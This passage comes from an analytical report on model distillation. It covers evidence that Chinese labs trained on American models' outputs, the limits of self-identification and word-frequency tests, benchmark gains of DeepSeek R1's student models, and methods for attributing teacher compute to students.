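Reuters concludes that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China. Government documents encourage the technique but don't tell companies to use American models. The papers are stronger evidence than an accusation because the people who did the work wrote them, but they describe specialised student models and don't show how the companies trained their flagship models. According to the Economist article, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind.

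### Text that other models left on the web

DeepSeek built R1 from a pre-trained model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. In the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it pre-trained this base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data. But it noticed that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it accepts that the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly.

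This explanation only partly answers OpenAI's accusation, and outsiders can't easily check it. If it is right, V3 could resemble ChatGPT even though nobody at DeepSeek set out to distil it, but some of V3's ability would still come from OpenAI's models.

Olmo 3's pre-training text, which its developer publishes, gives a clue to how common such pages are. It contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek, according to *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026). Many of the mentions must come from people writing about ChatGPT, so they don't measure how much of the text ChatGPT wrote. In the same study, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model, which had received no training as an assistant, identified itself as a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers to questions about its identity. Base models trained on more recent text generally reacted more strongly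 when the researchers fine-tuned them on chatbot answers, which fits the idea that newer web text contains more AI writing. Pythia, an older model, showed no such effect.

### Asking a model what it is

If a model says it is Claude, people often take this as a sign that it learned from Claude. According to The Insider, a screenshot of Kimi K3 calling itself Claude spread on social media soon after the model's release, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis that found K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026), K3 said it was Claude in 4 of 10 runs with no instructions to adopt any identity, and Zhipu's GLM did so in none of 10. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 17% to 69% for K3 and 0% to 28% for GLM.

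Anthropic says that Zhipu collected over 3 million exchanges with Claude. If that is true and the answers were used to train this GLM model, its result shows that the test can miss a model trained on Claude's output. Developers can produce such a result by training the model to give its own name, which is a normal part of making a chatbot.

False alarms are also common when a model's use of another model's name is taken as a sign of distillation. In *Some models don’t identify with their official name* (2026), 38 of 102 models gave another model's name at least once without being prompted to. The rate was 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39% for Kimi K2.5, 16% for DeepSeek V3 and 23% for Mercury 2, from the American company Inception. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek, but only when asked in Chinese. If giving another model's name proved distillation, Anthropic would be implicated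 too.

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* offers an explanation for some of these mistakes. The researchers collected several teacher models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed every example that mentioned a model or a laboratory, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. As a control, they trained copies on human-written answers to the same questions. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, Olmo 3's base model called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% in the control. After training on GPT-4o's answers, it called itself GPT 70.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% in the control.

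The researchers think that the base model had already learned from the web to associate Claude's writing style with the name Claude, so fine-tuning a student towards that style also leads it to call itself Claude. To test this, they had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in a crude "caveman" style and repeated the training on three assistant models. Nearly all the effect disappeared in two of them, but about half remained in DeepSeek-V3.1. The students also tended to identify as an older, more famous model in the teacher's family, so the name they give is a poor guide to which model taught them.

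Newer teachers such as GPT-5.5 left a much weaker trace, perhaps because their style is less like the older chatbot writing on the web. Students of recent models might therefore be harder to detect. The researchers ran each set-up only once and used 22 questions, so the small differences between models may not be real, but a shift from 2.8% to 52.8% is too large to be noise.

Testers also need to know what they are testing. A company that hosts a model can add hidden instructions to every request, and the survey of 102 models excluded 25 others for this reason. Anthropic also claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some customers' requests to Claude. This is a worse problem, because an answer of "I'm Claude" from such a service could be correct. Testers can avoid both problems by running a downloaded copy of the model, but only if the developer has released one.

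### Comparing word frequencies and outputs

Every model overuses some words and punctuation, and a student trained on its text is likely to pick up the habit. A tester can therefore collect text from the suspected student and from several possible teachers, count how often certain words occur in each, and calculate which teacher's rates best fit the student's. If a word occurs randomly at an average rate, and a sample of a given length should contain λ occurrences of it, the log-likelihood of seeing k is

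k log λ − λ

plus a term that is the same for every candidate.

Suppose a word appears 10 times per million words in human writing and 100 times per million in the teacher's. It appears 8 times in a 100,000-word sample from the student. The expected count is 1 if the student writes like a person and 10 if it writes like the teacher. The log-likelihoods, leaving out a term they share, are −1 and 8.42, so the count is about 12,000 times more likely under the teacher's rate. Combining evidence from hundreds of words can distinguish the two cases even more clearly, but real words come in clusters, so this calculation overstates the certainty.

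But the teacher also has to be compared with other AI models. Suppose another model, which learned from the teacher or from the same web pages, uses the word 80 times per million words. Its expected count is 8 and its log-likelihood is 8.64, so it fits the student slightly better than the true teacher does. The test can therefore give strong evidence that the student learned from AI writing but little evidence of which model wrote it. It works best in a controlled experiment, where the researcher trains the student on a single teacher and knows that this teacher is among the candidates. Commercial models have often learned from text by several other models, and the real teacher may be one that nobody tested.

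A developer can also remove the signature, on purpose or by accident. In the caveman experiment, rewriting the answers in another style removed it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used a second OpenAI model to translate o1's answers, which presumably left some of the second model's habits in the text as well.

The broadest method gives two models the same prompts and scores how similar their whole answers are, for instance by training a classifier to tell them apart or by comparing numerical summaries of the text. The Economist article reports that Chinese models bear a "measurable resemblance" to American ones. A resemblance score needs a baseline, because two unrelated strong models still agree on most questions that have one right answer. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers because there are many ways to be wrong, but both models may have learned a mistake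 from the same website.

Even a well-measured resemblance between two models doesn't show which one learned from the other. Release dates can rule out some directions, but they don't show whether one model learned from the other or both learned from a third. Many groups trained models on similar collections of R1's solutions in 2025, and those models could easily resemble each other more than they resemble models whose developers did their own reinforcement learning.

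The strength of the resemblance also does not show how much ability passed between the models. In the experiments on self-naming, the 397-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 called itself Claude 40.3% of the time after one training pass over 1,000 of Sonnet 4's answers, against 4.0% in the control. The researchers then asked it 20 questions about politically sensitive topics in China, and its positions had not moved to Claude's. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about Taiwan, while Sonnet 4 called Taiwan's status "complex and contested".

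## How much capability does a student gain?

The best-documented students are the six models that DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek published the recipe and trained a similar model without a teacher for comparison, and other laboratories later tested the students on a wide range of tasks.

DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models, each for two to three passes over the same 804,745 examples. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 395,285 examples in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 177,812 in general tasks such as writing and factual questions, and about 10,000 each in science and logic. The average example is 5,355 tokens long, so the set has about 4.3 billion tokens, 92% of them in mathematics or code.

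For each student, the table gives the score of an ordinary instruction-following model of the same family and size, followed by the student's score, both in per cent. The ordinary models' scores come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, and a dash marks a missing one.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 18.8 → 72.6 | 84.6 → 94.3 | 49.5 → 62.1 |
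| Qwen, 14 billion | 15.2 → 69.7 | 83.4 → 93.9 | 45.5 → 59.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 9.1 → 55.5 | 77.6 → 92.8 | 36.4 → 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.9 → 28.9 | 55.0 → 83.9 | 29.8 → 33.8 |
| Llama, 70 billion | – → 70.0 | – → 94.5 | – → 65.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 6.3 → 50.4 | 54.8 → 89.1 | 32.8 → 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The earlier scores are only approximate starting points. DeepSeek built the 7- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen students from Alibaba's specialised mathematics models, which were better at mathematics than the general ones. Scores also vary with the tester. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen team measured the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model at 18.8%, while Muennighoff and colleagues measured it at 26.7%. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, gives 15.7%. These differences are far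 too small to explain a gain of around 50 points.

GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions with four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scores 33.8%, only about 9 points above guessing, whereas R1 scores 71.5%, 46.5 points above it. On MATH500, the student scores 83.9% and R1 scores 97.3%. The student therefore came much closer to R1 in mathematics than in science.

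The largest Qwen student, with 32 billion parameters, does nearly as much arithmetic per token as its teacher, R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The 14-billion-parameter student is the largest that does much less arithmetic per token than R1.

### Text or probabilities?

DeepSeek describes training these students by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a stored set of written examples. This contradicts a footnote in which Epoch AI describes them as distilled in the strict sense, with access to R1's probabilities for every token. DeepSeek's list of training settings includes a learning rate, a batch size and a maximum length, but nothing for matching probabilities, such as a temperature. The students also use Qwen's and Llama's vocabularies, so R1's probabilities and theirs would not have corresponded to the same tokens.

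DeepSeek generated about 600,000 of the reasoning examples with an intermediate version of R1 rather than the finished model and kept only the correct solutions. For the other 200,000 or so, it reused part of the training data for its earlier V3 model, and sometimes had V3 write out the thinking before an answer.

So the scores in the table show what a student can gain from a teacher's text alone.

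### From scores to compute savings

Epoch AI converts scores like these into compute, and explained the usual method in a 2025 essay on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. An analyst takes a family of models with known pre-training compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to benchmark score. The analyst then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the improved model's score and divides that by the compute used to train the unimproved model. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. For o1 on GPQA it was about 9, meaning that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1's score.

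Epoch AI reports in its April 2026 essay that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach the R1 students' scores several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Readers can follow the reasoning by hand using the published scores of undistilled Qwen2.5 models.

| Undistilled Qwen2.5 model | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55.0 | 29.8 |
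| 3 billion | 67.2 | 30.3 |
| 7 billion | 77.6 | 36.4 |
| 14 billion | 83.4 | 45.5 |
| 32 billion | 84.6 | 49.5 |
| 72 billion | 83.6 | 49.0 |

If Alibaba trained every size on the same text, pre-training compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8% on GPQA, between the undistilled 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. By interpolation, an undistilled model would need about 5 billion parameters to match it, and so about three times the pre-training compute. On MATH500 the student scored 83.9%, about the same as the undistilled models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Matching that score without distillation would therefore take between 9 and 48 times the compute, and the data can't narrow the range because scores stop rising after 14 billion parameters.

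Part of that saving came from Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, which DeepSeek used as its starting point. Before distillation, that model scored 62.6% on MATH500, about the score the table implies for a general model of 2.4 billion parameters.

The estimate for the 32-billion-parameter student is less certain, because no undistilled model in the family scored as high. A rough S-curve through all six sizes gives compute savings of about 11 times on GPQA and 21 times on MATH500. But a curve through only the three largest sizes is almost flat on MATH500, so it would put the compute needed to reach 94.3% implausibly high. The "orders of magnitude" on MATH therefore depend heavily on how the analyst extends the curve beyond the data. Epoch AI's 2025 essay makes the related point that very large gains may describe a purely hypothetical training run, since there isn't enough text in the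 world to carry it out.

The extension of the curve accounts for only part of the difference, because the students did improve more in mathematics. One reason is that about half of their training examples were mathematics, while just over 1% were science. Programs can also check the answers to mathematics problems, so DeepSeek could discard faulty solutions in bulk.

A lack of stored facts may be another reason. A student can work out a mathematical answer by applying a method carefully, but a chemistry question may require a fact it has never stored. This probably matters most for the smallest students. But Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that GPQA scores among open models of a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month, so a shortage of stored facts can't have been the main limit on most of them.

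Both estimates also leave out the compute used to run the student. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o used 711. When Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it attributed about half of the gain to each. That split rests on a guess that the model was an earlier Claude with reasoning training added. If the same is roughly true of the R1 students, extra compute at every use offsets much of their apparent saving in training compute.

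### The same model without a teacher

A student of a reasoning model learns to reason at length, which it could have learned by trial and error, and also gains whatever only the teacher could supply. DeepSeek's comparison partly separates these two gains. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts per step, and called the result Qwen2.5-32B-Zero.

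| 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-following version | 18.8 | 84.6 | 49.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Fine-tuned on R1's text | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On MATH500, reinforcement learning alone produced 7.0 points of the student's 9.7-point gain, nearly three-quarters. It produced about half of the gain on the AIME and a little less than half on GPQA. So most of the improvement was available without a teacher on the benchmark where distillation appears to save the most compute. The ordinary version's scores come from the Qwen team and the others from DeepSeek, but a difference of a few points between their measurements would not change this conclusion much.

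Measuring borrowed capability requires two runs that use equal amounts of the developer's own compute, and these two did not. The reinforcement learning run, which had no teacher, made over 5 million attempts, while the student processed at most about 2.4 million teacher examples, counting repeats. The reinforcement learning run therefore probably used more of the developer's own compute, yet it scored lower. If so, the gaps between the last two rows (26 points on the AIME, 3 on MATH500 and 7 on GPQA) understate how much capability the student borrowed.

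But this depends on how good DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was. Later in 2025, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with as many parameters as the R1 student, scored higher than it on both the 2024 AIME (79.5%) and GPQA (65.6%), according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. If Alibaba got there mainly by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's run fell well short of what the method could do, and the student gained less from distillation than the comparison suggests. When the Qwen team tested both methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, distillation still did better, using about a tenth of the GPU time.

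The model trained without a teacher may still have had help from other models, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 at about the same time as OpenAI's o1, and its training text may have included reasoning that other models had written. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. About 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 7.9% to 22.3%. Reinforcement learning therefore works without reasoning from other models, but 22.3% is well below the 55.5% that R1's student reached from a slightly newer model of the same size.

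### From imitating style to imitating reasoning

Researchers have previously doubted that copying a stronger model transfers real ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of ability showed that they had closed little of the gap on tasks their training data did not cover well.

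Reasoning traces let a student learn from detailed working as well as answers. A ChatGPT answer from 2023 gave the student a conclusion and perhaps a short explanation. An R1 mathematics example contains about 6,000 tokens of working, including attempts, checks and corrections, and DeepSeek kept only examples with correct final answers. The results look almost like the reverse of those from 2023, with large gains on tests with checkable answers and lower scores in conversation. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student's scores on a wider set of tests, again with the ordinary version as the baseline. Ettinger and colleagues measured the PopQA and AlpacaEval scores, and the Qwen team measured the rest.

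| What the test covers | Benchmark | Ordinary version | R1 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | ZebraLogic | 26.1 | 69.6 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench | 26.4 | 54.5 |
| Mathematics set after the student's release | AIME 2025 | 12.8 | 49.6 |
| General academic knowledge | MMLU-Redux | 83.9 | 88.2 |
| Little-known facts | PopQA | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| Following precise instructions | IFEval | 79.5 | 72.5 |
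| Following instructions over several turns and languages | Multi-IF | 63.2 | 31.3 |
| Calling software tools | BFCL | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Open-ended conversation | AlpacaEval | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The student may score lower than the ordinary version because it missed the training that made that version a good assistant, rather than because distillation destroyed anything. DeepSeek appears to have started this student from Alibaba's base model, before Alibaba had taught it to follow instructions, and DeepSeek's examples did little to replace that training. DeepSeek acknowledges that most of the examples are single exchanges, which may limit the students in longer conversations. This student's score on several-turn instructions is half the ordinary version's.

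A comparison based only on mathematics would overstate the student's general ability. The drop in conversational performance also varies with the test. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests, the student's score fell only from 74.5 to 60.8.

#### New problems and other languages

The February 2025 competition problems are a useful check because nobody could have trained the student on them. The student's score on these problems rose from 12.8% to 49.6%, which shows that it learned skills that carry over to new problems. But 49.6% is far below the 72.6% it scored on the 2024 problems, while R1 fell only from 79.8% to about 75%.

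That fall might mean that the student learned narrower methods than its teacher's, or that the 2024 problems were in the starting model's pre-training text. At 32 billion parameters, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model also lost about a third of its score between the two years, which favours the second explanation. At 14 billion, the ordinary model lost about a tenth and the student over a third, which favours the first. Thirty problems a year are too few to tell which is right. Ettinger and colleagues measured the same 32-billion-parameter student at 56.3% on the 2025 problems, two problems higher than the Qwen team's result.

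The students show a clearer weakness when problems are translated. The Qwen team tested the Qwen student on the 2024 AIME problems in other languages, and its score fell from 72.6% to 44.6%, while QwQ-32B's fell only from 79.5% to 68.0%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student, which had nearly matched the Qwen student in English, fell to 29.3%. DeepSeek's mathematics examples are mainly in Chinese and English, and the skill the students learned from them seems to depend partly on the language of the question.

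These weaknesses come from the recipe, and other recipes avoid them. Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which learned from larger Qwen3 models, scored 67.3% on the 2025 AIME, 85.0 on IFEval and 71.2 on Multi-IF, well ahead of the R1 student, which has four times as many parameters. The Qwen3 model also started from a newer base model, so distillation doesn't explain the whole lead.

#### Reliability and range

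Kim and colleagues found that distillation can widen the range of problems a student solves. Given 256 tries at each problem in the 2025 AIME, the smallest student distilled from R1 solved 70.0% of them at least once. Its starting model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512 tries.

Their own student, which had learned only from problems within its starting model's range, improved its accuracy on MATH500 from 60% to 68% but got worse at the hardest questions. The starting model had solved 18 questions between one and four times in 256 tries. The new student failed every try on seven of them, compared with two for the R1 student. A higher average score can therefore hide a loss on the hardest questions, where a measure of capability should be most sensitive.

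A student can also end up worse overall, as Kajitsuka and colleagues found in mathematics. Even on their 15 reasoning tasks, where the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average, at least one student finished below its starting score on four tasks with one pair of teachers and on five with the other.

#### Factual knowledge

The flat PopQA score fits broader findings about factual knowledge. Li argues that a model can learn a better method of reasoning without growing, but needs parameters to store each unrelated fact separately, such as the year someone founded a museum. To test this, he wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and put them to 201 models. He fitted a line to the results of 93 open models and found that scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters at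 a time, total parameters predicted knowledge better than the number in use.

That last finding matters for the R1 students. The 32-billion-parameter student does almost as much arithmetic per token as R1 but has only a twentieth of its total parameters. Li's line predicts that a model of that size will score about 21 points lower on his questions than one of R1's size, regardless of which model it was distilled from.

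Li also checked whether newer models score higher on factual questions than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, a period in which distillation became routine, factual scores at a fixed size rose by about 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over a similar period, scores rose by 2.0 points a month on GPQA and by 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. If training on stronger models' text had added many more facts to small models, their factual scores should have risen too.

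This is indirect evidence about distillation, because Li did not compare distilled students with matched models trained without a teacher. His test also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, which lowers the scores of cautious models, including some newer ones that refuse often.

A student can apparently still learn individual facts, including false ones, from its teachers, even though its size limits how much it can hold in total. Two unrelated models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. But when Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was compared with GPT-4o, a Llama model, a Mistral model and a Qwen model, it gave the same wrong answer as the other model on 36 to 50% of the obscure questions that both got wrong. Li thinks the most likely cause is heavy training on text from several models.

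### Savings across many abilities

Developers usually want a model that is good at many things, and compute savings on a single benchmark are weak evidence of savings across many tasks. For a broader estimate, Epoch AI looks for cases where a model kept about 95% of the original performance across a range of tests, and finds two rough examples.

Olmo 3 learned partly from other developers' models. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which is the same size, so its pre-training took about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, but Ettinger and colleagues claim only to have narrowed the gap. Their table of results supports the weaker claim. The updated version, Olmo 3.1, beats Qwen3-32B on 7 of 16 benchmarks. It is well ahead at following instructions, with 93.8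 against 86.5 on IFEval, and well behind on GPQA, with 57.5 against 67.3.

Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because the Olmo team also made many other changes, any of which could account for part of the saving. The team filtered and mixed its pre-training text in new ways and added a stage of 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and reasoning, which included thinking traces. It then fine-tuned the model on synthetic reasoning, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and applied reinforcement learning. The model improved at each of these later stages.

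The bound would hold if Olmo 3 had a teacher and the model it is compared with had none, but the Qwen team also used another model's solutions when it trained its largest Qwen3 models. The comparison therefore measures the difference between two training recipes that both used teachers, and the full effect of having a teacher could be larger or smaller than six.

Epoch AI's other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes OpenAI distilled from their larger siblings. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, but Epoch AI infers from their speed that the mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters. In head-to-head comparisons, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Voters may often ask questions that both models handle easily, so the 56% figure probably understates the gap. Epoch AI notes that the mini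 models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that need a lot of factual recall, as one would expect of smaller models from Li's results.

Neither case shows exactly how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3 needed fewer training tokens and the mini models needed fewer parameters, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tokens the mini models trained on. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce compute several-fold while keeping broad ability. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of skills.

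## What does a student cost if its teacher is counted?

Epoch AI's estimate that distillation can cut compute several-fold covers only the student's compute. Someone also had to train the teacher and run it to produce the training data. Epoch AI lists these and the student's own training as separate sources of compute, and an analyst can include some or all of them. Depending on which are included, the total for one of DeepSeek's R1 students ranges from about 4.5 × 10^20 to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of nearly ten thousand.

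### Four totals for one student

The student in this example has 7 billion parameters. The narrowest total includes only its fine-tuning. One pass through DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of examples takes 6 × 7 billion × 4.3 billion, or 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepSeek made two to three passes, or about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

A broader total also includes the compute R1 used to generate the examples. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, a third as many as training on one. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating 4.3 billion tokens took at least 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

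The real figure is higher. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, R1's unusual attention mechanism roughly doubles the arithmetic for answers of about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek also used compute to generate wrong solutions that it then discarded. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company used 5,000 hours of H800 chip time on its fine-tuning data. At the chip's peak speed of about 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second, that would be 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, but chips run far below their peak when they generate text. The true figure is probably between a few times 10^20 and a few times 10^21 FLOP.

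The student's own pre-training is much larger. If Alibaba trained the general 7-billion-parameter model on all 18 trillion tokens in its Qwen2.5 text collection, this took 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but Alibaba doesn't say how much of the collection each model saw. DeepSeek started from the mathematics version of this model, which Alibaba made by continuing the general model's pre-training on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*). This adds at least 4 × 10^22 FLOP and brings the student's own compute to about 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

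The widest total also includes training the teacher. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then trained the model to handle longer texts and to reason, using about a tenth as many chip hours as pre-training. Training the teacher therefore took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

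Epoch AI's figure of about 4 × 10^24 is slightly higher because it includes an estimated 6.1 × 10^23 for the first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had not yet published the number of attempts the model made at each training step, so Epoch AI assumed 65,536, as in the company's earlier work, and called this its biggest uncertainty. DeepSeek later reported 512. With that correction, Epoch AI's method gives about 5 × 10^21 for this round.

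| What the total includes | FLOP added | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 4.5 × 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^20 |
| Writing the examples | 3.2 × 10^20 or more | 7.7 × 10^20 |
| Pre-training the student | 8.0 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| Training the teacher | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

Including the teacher raises the student's total compute to about five times its own, or six times with Epoch AI's figure for R1. Generating the examples would add less than half a percent to the student's own compute, even if DeepSeek generated ten tokens for every one it kept. Epoch AI's database counts pre-training and post-training but leaves out synthetic data, so it would list this student at about 8.0 × 10^23.

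The widest total in the table omits the teachers of the student's base model. Alibaba used two 72-billion-parameter models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to write some of the pre-training text for Qwen2.5 and its mathematics version. Pre-training a model of that size on the 7 trillion tokens of Qwen2 text takes about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the extra mathematical text takes another 3 × 10^23. Together that is nearly as much as R1, and including it would raise the student's total to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen2 itself learned partly from model-written text, so an analyst who counts earlier teachers has to decide how far back to go.

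### Dividing up a shared teacher

R1 was the teacher for six student models, and people also used it directly, so there are at least three defensible ways to count its training compute toward the 7-billion-parameter student's total.

Marginal attribution counts only the additional compute needed to make the student. For DeepSeek, this was the fine-tuning alone, because the company had already created the 800,000 examples to train R1 and anyone could download Alibaba's base model. For a group without the examples, it would also include the compute to generate them.

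Shared attribution divides the teacher's compute among the models that benefited from it. Splitting 3.5 × 10^24 equally among R1 and its six students assigns 5 × 10^23 to each. The compute can also be divided by use. If R1 wrote a trillion tokens for its users, the 4.3 billion tokens in the examples would be 0.4% of its output, and the six students' combined share would be only 1.5 × 10^22. Under either method, each new use, including the training of other groups' models on R1's solutions, lowers the earlier students' shares, so the compute attributed to a model would keep falling long after its developer had finished training it.

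Full attribution charges the whole teacher to every student, on the grounds that none of them could exist without it.

| Attribution | Charged to the 7-billion-parameter student | R1's training compute charged to all six students |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 4.5 × 10^20 | 0 |
| Shared equally with R1 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Full | 4.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Full attribution gives a sensible answer for one student but overcounts compute when students are added together. Adding up the six students counts R1's training six times, and including R1 itself makes it seven. The sum contains 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of teacher training, although DeepSeek used only 3.5 × 10^24.

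The same double counting can occur without distillation, when a developer releases several models built on one base. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) avoids it by counting a base model only once when its developer also released a fine-tuned version. A similar rule for teachers would work in a sum over a whole field, but it doesn't determine what any one student cost.

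The right attribution therefore depends on the question. Marginal attribution shows how much compute a developer needs to make another capable small model now that R1 is available. Full attribution shows how much a laboratory would need without access to anyone else's models. Only shared attribution gives the correct total when summed over many models, but each model's share depends on an arbitrary rule.

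### When distillation beats ordinary training

All these totals are for a student that already exists. A developer who hasn't yet trained anything can either train a teacher and then a student, or spend the same compute training the small model directly. Busbridge and colleagues, whose work on the limits of copying came up earlier, designed their experiments to compare these options.

"Distillation Scaling Laws" trained teachers and students on separate parts of a collection of English web text, with up to 512 billion tokens for a single model. One set of runs used six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters and trained students of many sizes from each, with fixed amounts of student compute. Another kept four students fixed and varied the teacher's size and training text. A third paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. Varying the two models separately made it possible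 to separate the effect of a better teacher from that of a bigger student or more text.

Only the teacher's own loss turned out to matter. Two teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced equally good students. The law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted has the form

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. The other letters are fitted constants, except for g, which represents the capacity gap. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises g, because a weak student has more trouble imitating a strong teacher. The law's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

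To compare methods fairly, they also wrote down the compute. Using the approximation of two operations per parameter for each prediction, their formula becomes

total = 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

N_T is the teacher's size and D_T is the number of tokens it trained on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute the teacher uses to calculate its probabilities for the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues include or leave out the last two terms depending on the developer's situation.

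Suppose a teacher of 7 billion parameters trains on 140 billion tokens and then teaches a student of 1 billion parameters over 100 billion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, calculating the teacher's probabilities takes 1.4 × 10^21 and training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10^21. The total is about 13 times the compute used to train the student alone. By the formula, calculating the teacher's probabilities takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher is over three times the student's size. Developers can save part of this compute by storing the probabilities and reusing them for several students.

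When total compute includes the teacher's training, ordinary training always gives a lower loss than distillation. Busbridge and colleagues say this should be no surprise, since otherwise training a teacher and then distilling it would beat optimising the small model directly. They advise a developer who has no teacher and wants one good model of a given size to train it the ordinary way.

If the teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, after which ordinary training catches up. That amount is higher for larger students. If the compute budget has to cover the teacher too, the best way to divide it depends on the size of the student and of the budget. For a student above about 10 billion parameters and a budget above 10^25 FLOP, training the student, training the teacher and computing the teacher's probabilities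 should each take about a third. For a student below 3 billion parameters and a budget below 10^21 FLOP, most of the compute should go to training the teacher.

These results are for pre-training loss on web text. DeepSeek's experiments loosely suggest the opposite for reasoning. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without a teacher about the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the two models do similar amounts of arithmetic per token. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME and the Qwen model 47.0%, while the Qwen student trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6%. A developer who already had both base models would therefore have got a better small model by applying reinforcement learning to the large one and training the small one on its solutions.

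The test did not use equal compute. DeepSeek did further training after R1-Zero to produce R1, and including V3-Base's pre-training would roughly double the student's total. DeepSeek's direct run may also have been poor, given how well Alibaba's QwQ-32B did later. Still, the result suggests that the case for ordinary training is weaker when the small model lacks a method of solving problems.

### Paying for the data: phi-4

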